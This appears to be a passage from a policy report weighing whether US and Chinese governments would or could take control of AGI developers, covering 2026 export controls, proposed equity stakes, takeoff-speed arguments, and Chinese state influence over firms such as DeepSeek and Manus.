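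The other reason is the Pentagon's poor record with software. In the 1980s it promoted its own programming language, Ada, to bring order to its weapons programs. The military services resisted common standards, and the separate language made it harder for the Pentagon to benefit from commercial software, which was improving much faster. One Pentagon executive admitted that any existing language would have been better. A government that cut an AI company off from the rest of the industry might run into the same trouble, although this would matter less if the company were already far ahead.

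### The predictions against the record

Leung was right that the United States would turn to export controls, as the 2022 chip rules showed. Her doubts were about software, and they were not really tested until June 2026, when the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, a version the company had released to the public. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Trump put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of the matter, and senior officials met Anthropic's managers a few days later.

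Cryptography was hard to contain because people could copy the software and run it anywhere. But Anthropic runs Fable on computers that it controls, so it can shut out a customer whenever officials tell it to. Controls on this kind of software can therefore affect a company's business much more than Leung's comparison suggests, though they do less to hold back a rival country. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind the leading American laboratories and give away similar models. If so, Leung's pessimism about containment still looks sound.

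A general rule that bars a type of chip from the Chinese market is steering, because the chipmaker still decides everything else. The controls on Anthropic come closer to direction, since they single out one company's models. The voluntary review process for new models, which Trump had created by executive order shortly before, is steering as long as developers are free to decline.

Leung's prediction of a split between famous companies that refuse military work and quieter ones that accept it is harder to judge, because by 2026 a single company could be on both sides. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic while the National Security Agency was using its products, according to a headline on TechSpot, the site that published Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). Leung's broader point, that the state would find suppliers despite public objections, has held up better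 than her division of firms into two groups.

Researchers played little visible part in the big decisions of 2026, as Leung expected. Cabinet members and chief executives discussed the equity stakes, and officials dealt with Anthropic's senior managers over the export controls. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers may influence a company without appearing in the news, and some of the executives used to be researchers.

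Events have departed most clearly from Leung's model on who wants restraint. Leung expected the state to limit the technology's risks while firms resisted. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both backed proposals to pace the development of frontier AI, but Trump rejected the proposals, citing competition with China. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The same rivalry had given the government a reason to restrict exports, as Leung predicted.

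### Equity stakes, public ownership and the accord

In Leung's model, the state can fund research and make law, but there is no obvious place for a government that becomes a shareholder. By June 2026, American officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving the government shares. Thubron reports that the talks centred on companies handing over equity voluntarily. Sam Altman of OpenAI had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

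OpenAI offered a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted every American AI developer to put the same share into a public fund. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, this would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not held talks about a stake by July. When TIME later asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might".

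The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. The U.S. government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and became its largest shareholder, but took no seats on the board. At U.S. Steel it acquired a "golden share", which carried no equity but let it veto plant closures and other important decisions. A passive 5% stake in OpenAI would count as steering, while a golden share that let officials veto the release of a model would count as direction, even if the government received no profit.

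Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, claims that the nationalization of AI has already begun, because he counts equity stakes, subsidies, government orders and export controls as its early forms. Most of these leave the main decisions with the companies, so they are still forms of steering. His more useful point is that a company might offer shares to the state because letting the public share in the profits may help it avoid harsher rules, antitrust cases or a forced break-up. This fits reasonably well with Leung's model, which treats public concern as a growing constraint on firms.

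Kalash also warns that a government might hesitate to investigate or regulate a company it partly owns. An equity stake could then reduce the state's power over AI firms, because its main advantage over them is the law. He therefore wants a separate fund to hold any shares, with limited or suspended voting rights and no power over what the models produce.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed going much further, with the government taking 50% of the big AI companies and a public fund holding the shares. A Reuters column by Mike Dolan describes the fund as giving the public a role in deciding the technology's future. If the shares carried votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and with a few allies among the other shareholders it could choose the board. That would be a takeover, and in practice probably a seizure. The column also cites the historian Nicholas Mulder, who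 counts half a trillion dollars of assets that governments worldwide have taken since 2020, in the first such wave since the 1970s. Forecasts that assume governments no longer want ownership may therefore be out of date.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose outright nationalization, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets. The government would turn the companies into public agencies, moving their research to something like the existing national laboratories and running their data centres like public utilities. A government could conceivably end up owning the leading AI laboratories because investors had stopped believing in AGI, whereas in Bostrom's scenario it seizes a company because the company is about to succeed.

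None of these ownership plans had become policy by the end of September 2026, when Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and security measures, and CoinGape describes it as voluntary. It is a fairly weak form of steering, because a company that broke it might lose favour with the president but could keep its models and customers.

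## The view that states would not or could not take over

Leung expected the American state to get most of what it wanted from AI companies without owning them. Other writers expected governments to get much less, because they would either never try to take over an AGI developer or try and fail.

Alarm among officials weakens the claim that states would not take over AGI developers more than the claim that they could not, though people often conflate the two. A government that is unwilling to act may change its mind within a few months if something frightens it, but fear will not give it the necessary skill or time. The two claims also need different evidence. Years of governments leaving AI companies alone are some evidence that they did not want to take over, but hardly any evidence that they were unable to, because none of them was trying.

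### Inattention, and who was building AGI

Much early writing about AI risk assumed, without argument, that governments would leave developers alone. In 2024 a commenter on an online forum traced this to an old belief in "an inattentive humanity". The commenter wrote that the belief made sense when people expected a fast takeoff. But with even a few years of slow takeoff, some sort of government control seemed "almost certain" to the commenter, because governments can easily take charge of such decisions and doing so is plainly their job. This explains well why so few people studied the question, but it gives no reason to think that governments will stay inattentive.

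Two surveys of AGI projects give some evidence of how little governments were doing. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to identify every active AGI project in the world. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey, he went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and the results of many web searches. He classified each project by seven attributes, including its type of institution, its country and any military connection. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the survey with a wider search and reclassified the older projects by the same rules. The table gives the counts from both surveys. A few projects appear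 twice because they had two types of institution.

| | Projects in the 2017 survey | Projects in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 72 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 7 |
| **Known military connection** | 10 | 9 |

The apparent fall in the share of projects with military connections, from 22% to 12.5%, is mostly due to the wider search, which turned up many small companies. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects, so the 10 with military connections made up only 14%.

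Fitzgerald and colleagues also defined a military connection broadly enough to include grants for basic research, even if the army or navy had no use in mind for the results. Most of the connected projects were American university groups with money from agencies such as DARPA. Two did more practical work. Cyc had analysed terrorism for US defence agencies, and a company that grew out of the Soar project advertised tactical applications. They found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

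These counts have serious limits. The researchers could confirm or rule out a military connection for only 11 of the 72 projects, and a secret programme would not appear in public sources. They left out deep-learning projects unless the developers said they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind met that test, but so did some hobby projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the number of projects of each type is not a good measure of who was ahead.

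Project size is probably more informative. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. The European Commission heavily funded one of these, the Human Brain Project, partly in the hope of reviving the European economy. That may be the closest any Western government had come to a big AGI project, and the funding rules limited it to civil purposes. The organisers of a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House had avoided associating the events with AGI.

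Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that governments may matter mainly as regulators of private work. This seems right if officials stay as uninterested as they were in 2020. It may not hold if they become alarmed late, because a government without its own project has more reason to take over a company.

### Markets and growth

Officials may see AGI coming and still not take over its developers because they believe in private enterprise. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis gave a fairly full version of this argument in their 2024 work on soft nationalization. American policymakers have given private companies a larger role in many industries since the 1980s, and they generally favour competition as a source of innovation. Cheng and Katzke thought policymakers would need a massive ideological shift to nationalize an industry this important to the economy.

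Adam Thierer, a free-market writer, makes a related case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work, and that officials who part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. His argument is about what governments should do, so it is little help in predicting their actions. The essay is decent evidence that free-market conviction had weakened by June 2026, because he was opposing proposals made that year by both Senator Sanders and Trump's officials for public stakes in AI companies.

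Cheng and Katzke also thought the companies were too big to take over. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, and buying it would not give a government any of the AI laboratories. A government could try to take only the laboratories, but the big companies had built their long-term plans around them, so shareholders would fight the takeover in court and in Congress. This part of the argument applies much less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which no larger company has absorbed.

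One reader of their post objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government very worried about superintelligence would find ways around the legal and economic problems. The reply was that owning a frontier laboratory is different from controlling it, and that officials would probably want only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons development or sales to China. A high price is unlikely to stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake, but even a very frightened government may prefer a cheaper option. The argument from markets therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt that a government would seize a laboratory, but little reason to doubt that it would direct one.

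A government may also hesitate because it needs the economic growth that AI brings. AI-related spending accounted for about 38% of American GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis cited by the technology news site Futurism, though some economists dispute the figure. Even if the true share were half that, a botched takeover could cause a recession. But officials who depend on an industry will also want to watch it closely, and they might take over a leading company in trouble to keep it running. Cheng and Katzke themselves note that the US government has taken over and bailed out very large private companies during economic crises.

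### Skill, staff and borders

The argument that governments could not take over usually starts with their lack of expertise. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, a talk she gave while working on her thesis, Leung (2019) argued that states were badly equipped to lead the early stages of AI governance. She said that technology moves faster than legislation, and that companies can see what is coming in real time. In her view, governments also have little technical knowledge of their own, so they either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late. They also govern single countries, whereas AI companies have staff and customers all over the world.

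Leung gave the example of firms that make DNA to order, which began voluntarily screening their customers in case someone wanted to make something dangerous. A couple of years later, the US government adopted the practice as policy. She also acknowledged that companies can't pass laws, that outsiders often have to check whether they keep their promises, and that she had no solution for what the public could do if a laboratory went wrong. A later forum commenter on the talk narrowed the claim further, arguing that companies may be the best placed to develop technical standards but that nobody should expect them to work out how antitrust law ought to change.

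Leung's talk was about who should write the first rules, not who will control the technology in the end. It is compatible with her thesis, in which the state becomes involved again later through the law. A government that is too slow and ignorant to write good rules can still give a crude order, such as a ban on releasing a model.

Governments did lag private developers in research money and talent, but a state can hire people, contract with companies that have them, or compel a company to do the work. Hiring is the hardest, since officials would have to match private salaries. Compulsion avoids much of the problem because the expertise comes with the company. Lack of skill is therefore a strong argument that a government could not start a laboratory from nothing, but a much weaker argument that it could not take over a working laboratory and keep its managers.

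It still matters a little in the second case. If managers at Merrow, the invented company, tell an official that a safety test is impossible or that the next model is a year away, and the official cannot read the results, the government has only nominal control. A 2025 forum post on government control of AGI considered a clever executive who pretends to comply while hiding progress. Its author thought this would fail against a determined government. That is probably true over several years but less certain over several months.

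#### Staff who can quit

A state that took over an AI developer might lose the employees who made the company worth taking over. Leung made a related point when she said that firms which offend public values lose customers and employees, which affects their profits. But when asked about the Google engineers who had refused to work for the government, she doubted that researchers could do much to change company strategy.

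Engineers could in any case find it harder to leave a state project than a private one. Cheng and Katzke's list of possible government measures includes stopping key staff from working for rival countries and, in the extreme, requiring them to work for the US government. (Whether American law would allow this is another matter.)

In one of their scenarios, set in early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer top researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, paid in advance. American companies cannot match this because they pay largely in shares that staff can't easily sell. Hundreds of researchers leave, and Washington steps in to stop the losses. The reasoning is plausible. Staff may discourage a takeover by threatening to quit, but threatening to leave the country is more likely to prompt one.

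#### Firms in many countries

The legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed a treaty in 2013 to stop dangerous AGI work from moving to countries that did not regulate it. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that such proposals respond to the worry that people could develop AGI anywhere with enough talent and modest computing resources. Tomasik had also listed moving abroad as one way to escape the American military. There was already some basis for this by 2020, since 20 of the 72 projects worked in more than one country. DeepMind was in four, and six projects were in both the United States and China.

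However, 32 of the projects had their headquarters in the United States, and most of the rest were in allied countries. The leading companies also now need enormous data centres, which take years to build elsewhere.

Operating in several countries may even expose a company to more than one government. Suppose a company called Merrow has 60% of its researchers in California and 40% in London, and runs all its models in Texas. If the US government seizes Merrow, it gets the models and most of the staff. It has no authority over the people in London, and the British government might let them carry on, hire them itself or forbid them to work for a foreign state. The American project would then be weaker than Merrow was. Operating across borders therefore seems more likely to reduce what a state gains from a takeover than to prevent one.

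### Whether technology companies rival states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in 2021 that a handful of technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence, after almost 400 years in which states had been the main actors. He included Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as well as American ones. He argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that these companies had enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. His programme at GZERO Media (2021) added that no government had the tools to deal with them.

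Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, applied this to AI in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They argued that AI strengthens the companies further because it is so complex and advances so quickly that governments can hardly make relevant rules in time. They also warned that governments might never catch up if they did not do so soon.

Walt (2021), a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* that "the smart money would be on states". He pointed out that states remain the dominant political form and that their number has grown steadily since 1945. It has grown because peoples without a state keep wanting the security and autonomy that only self-government can provide, and nobody looks to a technology company for either.

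Walt's side of the argument looks stronger for AGI developers than for the social media companies that Bremmer mainly had in mind. Those companies ruled over "digital space", where regulators had trouble following them. An AGI developer depends on data centers that stand on some state's territory and use its electricity. It relies on courts to enforce its contracts, and it has no army. A government can break up a company or arrest its managers, and the company cannot respond in kind. Bremmer partly acknowledged this himself. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes him as saying that the companies "face constraints on their power to act".

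The point about pace still holds, because a state with overwhelming force won't know when to use it if it has no idea what is happening inside a laboratory.

In 2025 Bremmer revisited his 2021 forecast, which, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, sketched three futures, including one in which states reasserted control over a fragmented digital world. His follow-up essay instead described a "frightening fusion" of technology power and state power. If that is right, it complicates forecasts of takeover, which all assume that officials and executives are different people with different interests. It is hard to count an order as state control when the official giving it owes his position to the company.

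### Too little time

A government could be willing, powerful and fairly competent and still act too late. Early writers about fast takeoff mostly took this argument for granted.

As a hypothetical example, suppose officials need four months to accept that a company is close to AGI, three months to agree on a response and find the legal authority, and five months to install new managers and secure the buildings. A seizure then takes a year. If AI needs three years to go from human level to far beyond it, the government finishes two years before that happens. If AI needs two weeks, it gets there while officials are still deciding whether the company is close to AGI.

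A government that had already passed the necessary law and placed its own staff inside the laboratory might cut the time needed for a takeover from a year to two months. That would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting six months, but not for one lasting two weeks. Directing a developer also takes less time than seizing it, because a government can issue an order to withhold a model in a day.

The usual reply is that a slow takeoff gives years of warning, but a fast one can too, if AI improves visibly for several years before it reaches human level. The officials in the example can then start their twelve months before takeoff begins. The argument from time therefore works only if takeoff is fast and nothing convinces officials beforehand. The second assumption has become much harder to believe since people began talking to capable chatbots every day.

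Advance warning would help governments only if they acted on it. In the 2024 forum discussion, one participant thought that politicians were unlikely to go from ordinary regulation to total nationalization within a couple of months, even in a fast takeoff, and expected government involvement to grow over two to five years. Another comment estimated that policymakers might need three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers. These are guesses, but they suggest that even a takeoff lasting a year or two could be too quick for governments to respond. If progress is slow, there may be no single event alarming enough to make a takeover seem necessary.

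### Control without consolidation

By 2024, few people who doubted nationalization still expected governments to stay out altogether. Cheng and Katzke considered government consolidation of frontier AI development "legally, politically, and practically unlikely". In the same post, they expected government control over the companies to keep growing one measure at a time as national security concerns increased, with total nationalization as a last resort.

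Sam Altman took a similar position on ownership in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Futurism, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Altman knows more than most people about what officials were saying to AI companies, but he also runs a company that the government might nationalize, so he has reasons to sound calm. His forecast also applies only to the current trajectory, so it excludes the kind of shock that people who expect seizure have in mind.

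Other executives were more concerned. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Elon Musk called this a good point. The warning suits Karp's business, which sells to the military, but the mechanism he describes would require only that the industry be unpopular and fall out with the armed forces, even without superintelligence or a takeoff.

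So far Altman has been right about state ownership. The export controls on Anthropic's models a few months later came closer to the state directing a developer, which his forecast did not cover.

### What depends on takeoff speed

The argument from time depends almost entirely on how fast takeoff is and how much warning comes before it. The argument from inattention also depends on speed, since inattention protects a company only while it lasts. If policymakers need three to five years to become properly worried, a company could get through a one-year takeoff without interference, but not a ten-year one.

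Officials' lack of skill matters more in a fast takeoff, because they have no time to learn or hire and must rely on what the company's managers tell them.

By contrast, the arguments about staff and borders become weaker as takeoff gets faster. Over two years, engineers who dislike the new management can find other jobs and a company can build data centres abroad, but hardly anyone can do either in two weeks. If AI is doing most of the research by then, resignations may not matter much to the government.

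A government's belief in markets and its dependence on growth are not directly tied to takeoff speed. They restrain it until officials think the danger outweighs the drawbacks of a takeover, which could happen early in a slow takeoff or never. A slow takeoff would probably increase the dependence, because the rest of the economy would have more years to come to rely on a few companies. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore give up the argument that governments would lack time to act, and most of the argument that they would not be paying attention, but can still reasonably doubt that governments will want to own the companies.

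## Whether China's party-state already controlled its AI firms

The arguments from markets, skill and staff mostly concern the American government. Many writers on an AI race thought these arguments did not apply to China, because they considered any Chinese AGI developer to be a state project already, whoever owned its shares. A forecaster who accepts this view needs to estimate the chance of takeover only for the United States.

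The assumption that the party-state already controlled China's AI firms had a reasonable basis. By the end of 2022 Chinese officials had several ways to make a technology company do what they wanted, and they had recently used some of them in public. But none of these powers amounted to managing a research laboratory, and much of the disagreement about China is over how much that matters.

### What officials could compel

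The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017) summarised the plan's three steps for China as catching up with the world's leading level of AI by 2020, achieving major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and becoming one of the major centres of AI innovation by 2030. The plan did not oblige any particular company to do anything. Oxford Analytica's *China's AI plan lays foundation for long-term strength* calls China's national AI plans aspirational, because they did little to set priorities, allocate resources or define responsibilities. The plans did signal to ministries and local governments that the central government would reward them for promoting AI.

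*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) describes how the Ministry of Science and Technology chose a "national team" of four companies in November 2017 to lead national AI platforms. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent computer vision for medical diagnosis, and iFlytek voice technology. SenseTime, a computer vision company, joined in 2018. None of the fields was general intelligence. Ding thought membership in the team might help Baidu work with car manufacturers and Tencent get hospital data, but might also dampen competition in those markets. The ministry could give or withhold this help, but that did not give it the right to run the companies' laboratories. Each company was already active in its field, so the ministry was probably endorsing choices the companies had made themselves.

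Military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between companies and the army, worried foreign governments more. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and from 2017 chaired a central commission to oversee it. The policy gave officials money, contracts and political backing to draw private companies into defence work. On its own, it did not require companies to give their models to the army, nor did it give the army a say in what civilian laboratories studied.

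Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 comes closer to a general duty to obey. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An executive who receives a request for user data or access to a system has no obvious safe way to refuse. But because the duty concerns intelligence work, it would be an odd basis for telling a company to train a larger model, though officials could conceivably use it to get a copy of a finished one.

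Two other tools put officials or party members inside the company. Ding reports that in the preceding few years more than 35 technology companies, including Baidu, had set up party committees, which evaluate a company's operations to ensure that it follows the party's objectives. A committee gives the party information and a way to apply pressure, but in a private firm it does not replace the board. Officials were also discussing "special management shares", stakes of about 1% that would carry a board seat and the right to monitor what the company published online. In 2021 a state-backed entity took such a stake in one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A director with special rights can watch closely and object to content, but one director out of three can't set a research programme.

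The strongest evidence for the assumption came from the campaign against technology firms. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant. It would have been the largest listing in history. Regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for monopolistic conduct in April 2021, and that July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Didi later left the exchange.

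The campaign showed that no Chinese technology company was strong enough to defy the state. Officials used it to decide where companies could raise money, how they treated competitors and what they did with data. They did not use it to take charge of any company's AI research, and by 2022 they were trying to reassure investors the campaign had frightened.

### Ministries, provinces and firms with their own aims

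Ding calls the idea that China's approach to AI is top-down and monolithic one of four myths about the country. In his account, agencies, companies, universities and local governments were pursuing their own interests while responding to broad signals from the centre. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its AI plan. Soon afterwards, according to Oxford Analytica, 18 provinces and cities had AI plans of their own.

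The ministries were also competing with one another. An earlier AI plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the industry, but the State Council's 2017 plan called for an office under only one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry then issued its own three-year plan after convening the top 30 companies to help develop the targets. By the time the new office opened, 15 agencies had a part in it. *AI Policy and China*, from DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, includes one interpretation of the 2017 plan as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters and another as "not a moonshot".

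Ownership was mixed too. Ding notes that the South African company Naspers held 33.3% of Tencent, and Yahoo held 15% of Alibaba. Local governments and state-owned companies set up "guidance funds" that put state money into start-ups, but these funds invested clumsily, and none of the 911 had yet sold a holding successfully.

This is good evidence that the central government was not coordinating Chinese AI as a single project in 2018. It is weaker evidence about how independent the companies were, because a company can pursue its own interests for years only because no official has objected. Ding was writing more than two years before officials stopped Ant's listing.

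The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argued that China under Xi had moved towards "party-state capitalism", in which the party puts its political survival and security ahead of growth, and party organisations and state shareholdings reach well into private companies. Their work is evidence against treating Chinese firms as ordinary private businesses. But the control they describe is meant to manage political risk. A party that worries about a company becoming a rival source of power will want to be able to discipline it, and it can do that without deciding how the company trains its models.

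Research on military-civil fusion also found a gap between policy and practice. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often overstated how far the policy had progressed, and that serious obstacles remained between private companies and the military. A policy to merge the civilian and military sectors suggests, if anything, that they were fairly separate when it began. Some companies nevertheless worked closely with the military.

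Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a different objection in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023). They argued that Chinese language models trailed the best American ones and relied heavily on foreign research and chips. If so, even complete control over Chinese companies would not have given the party-state a frontier AI project.

### Punishing a firm and running a project

Distinguishing the power to punish a firm from the ability to run a frontier research project clarifies much of the argument about China. An official can stop a share sale with a phone call and a plausible rule, but developing a better model takes chips, skilled engineers, and a way to tell which expensive experiments are worth running. Threats help little with this, particularly if the founder already wants to build AGI and is short of chips.

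The power to punish still matters a lot when forecasting a takeover. Officials can use it to direct a firm by forbidding a release, blocking a foreign sale or demanding access to a system. It also makes a later seizure easier, because managers know what happens to people who resist. But it does not show that officials are choosing the research, that the state has pooled the country's talent, or that officials know how close a given laboratory is to AGI.

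Baidu, the search company, is a useful case because nearly all of these tools applied to it, so it was as likely as any Chinese company of that period to be under state control already. It had a party committee and a place on the national team, it came under the intelligence law, and its main business depended on permission to run a search engine under strict censorship.

Yet Ding's details on Baidu mostly describe an international technology company. It traded on the Nasdaq in New York and had two research laboratories in Silicon Valley. It had employed Andrew Ng, the former head of Google Brain, for three years, and its chief operating officer, Qi Lu, came from Microsoft. Baidu made three of the 79 acquisitions of AI companies worldwide between 2012 and July 2017, and no other Chinese buyer made any.

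Baidu was on the national team for self-driving cars, but it also developed a family of large language models called Ernie. It unveiled a chatbot based on them in March 2023 but had to wait until the end of August to release it to the general public, when officials cleared it under that year's new rules on generative AI. The government clearly had a say over release, but there is much less sign that it decided what Baidu researched or whom it hired. By the earlier test, Baidu could not have refused an order about its chatbot and carried on with its business, but an order to build AGI by a certain date would have achieved little.

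The national team was also a poor guide to which firms would lead in AI. DeepSeek, whose models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, began in 2023, years after the ministry drew up its list. A hedge fund belonging to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded its work.

### How the assumption shaped reasoning about a race

The assumption that the party-state already controls China's AI companies has its largest effect when analysts compare the two countries. In an invented example, three American companies have 60, 50 and 40 units of computing power, and four Chinese companies have 35, 30, 20 and 15. The leading American company is ahead of the leading Chinese one by 60 to 35, and the American companies together lead by 150 to 100. But an analyst who treats the Chinese companies as one state project and the American companies as separate businesses will compare 60 with 100 and conclude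 that the United States is losing, which makes it seem natural for Washington to merge its own companies.

This remedy makes sense only if Chinese officials have pooled the four companies' chips and staff, or soon will. Otherwise, an American merger would have no Chinese merger to match, and it may frighten Chinese officials into carrying out the one Washington feared. Ding treated each country as a single pool in his index of national AI potential and scored China at 17 and the United States at 33, though he called the index a first-cut estimate and warned against relying on the exact numbers.

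The same reasoning put pressure on individual American companies. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the top US military officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google had recently decided not to renew its Project Maven contract, so his remark implied that the company was helping China's military while refusing to help America's. That implication depends on the assumption that the Chinese military could use whatever a Chinese firm or laboratory learned, which military-civil fusion aimed to make possible but had only partly achieved.

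Players in the 2024 simulation games found Chinese developers easier to nationalize than American ones. But the assumption that the party-state already controlled Chinese firms probably also shaped the games, so their results can't confirm it.

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai also warned that as the party-state extended its reach into companies, foreign governments came to treat Chinese firms as arms of the state and restricted them, and each side's defensive measures made the other feel less secure. Investment figures suggest that something like this happened in AI. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. President Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in some Chinese AI firms led many of the remaining foreign funds to withdraw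 or split off their Chinese branches.

State investors became much more active over the same years. The data company PitchBook counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Chinese industrial policy would probably have produced much of this growth anyway. Still, a policy that kept American money out of Chinese laboratories, on the ground that they served the state, left them with fewer non-state investors.

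By June 2026 the American and Chinese governments were each considering taking stakes in their own AI developers. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) compared the US government's reported talks with OpenAI and other laboratories to a Chinese state fund's plan to invest in DeepSeek. The similarity makes it harder to argue that China has state projects while the United States has private companies, though Washington was not necessarily copying Beijing.

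### DeepSeek's shareholders

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, shows how a Chinese state investor and a leading founder divided power. CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* describes a round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 10 billion from Tencent. The commercial investors bought into a partnership that Liang controls, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in roughly 1 billion yuan but invested directly, with voting rights and freedom to sell.

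DeepSeek was worth between $52 billion and $59 billion after the round, so if the fund paid the same price as other investors, it owns about 0.25% of the company. Liang kept roughly 84% of the control, so the fund can't outvote him unless it has unreported special rights. Its vote is more likely to be useful for getting information and reminding the company that the state is involved.

State institutions took a larger part in DeepSeek's next funding round, in October. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* put the round at about 100 billion yuan, twice the original target, and described many of the investors as backed by the state or big corporations. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records listed the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors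 in the partnership DeepSeek used for the round. They invested alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several private funds.

DeepSeek's reason for raising money in June also counts against the idea of a single national project. According to CIW News, it did so mainly to keep its staff. One important researcher had left to lead AI work at Xiaomi, another had gone to ByteDance for much higher pay, and a third had joined Tencent. DeepSeek needed a formal valuation to offer share options with a clear price. A government running Chinese AI as one programme would be unlikely to let its laboratories spend money hiring engineers away from one another.

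### Closing the exits

Officials have been much stricter about people, technology and companies leaving the country. Manus, which makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), tested how far the officials' authority reached. A Chinese start-up founded it, then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an American venture capital firm led an investment in it. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Thubron reports in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* that the parent company had kept engineering and research operations in Beijing and Wuhan.

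Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale of Manus to Meta in January 2026. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, and on 27 April the state planning agency told the parties to "cancel the acquisition transaction" (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). Meta had already absorbed Manus into its internal systems, and its spokesperson told CNN that the deal had complied with the law (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*).

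Someone familiar with the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mostly a warning to others, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus's August announcement that it was becoming independent again to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

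Manus tried to escape by relocating, as Tomasik described, but failed, probably because its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities even though its headquarters were not. The authorities thus showed considerable power over who may own a company, but they did not use the order to tell Manus what to build or take the company for themselves.

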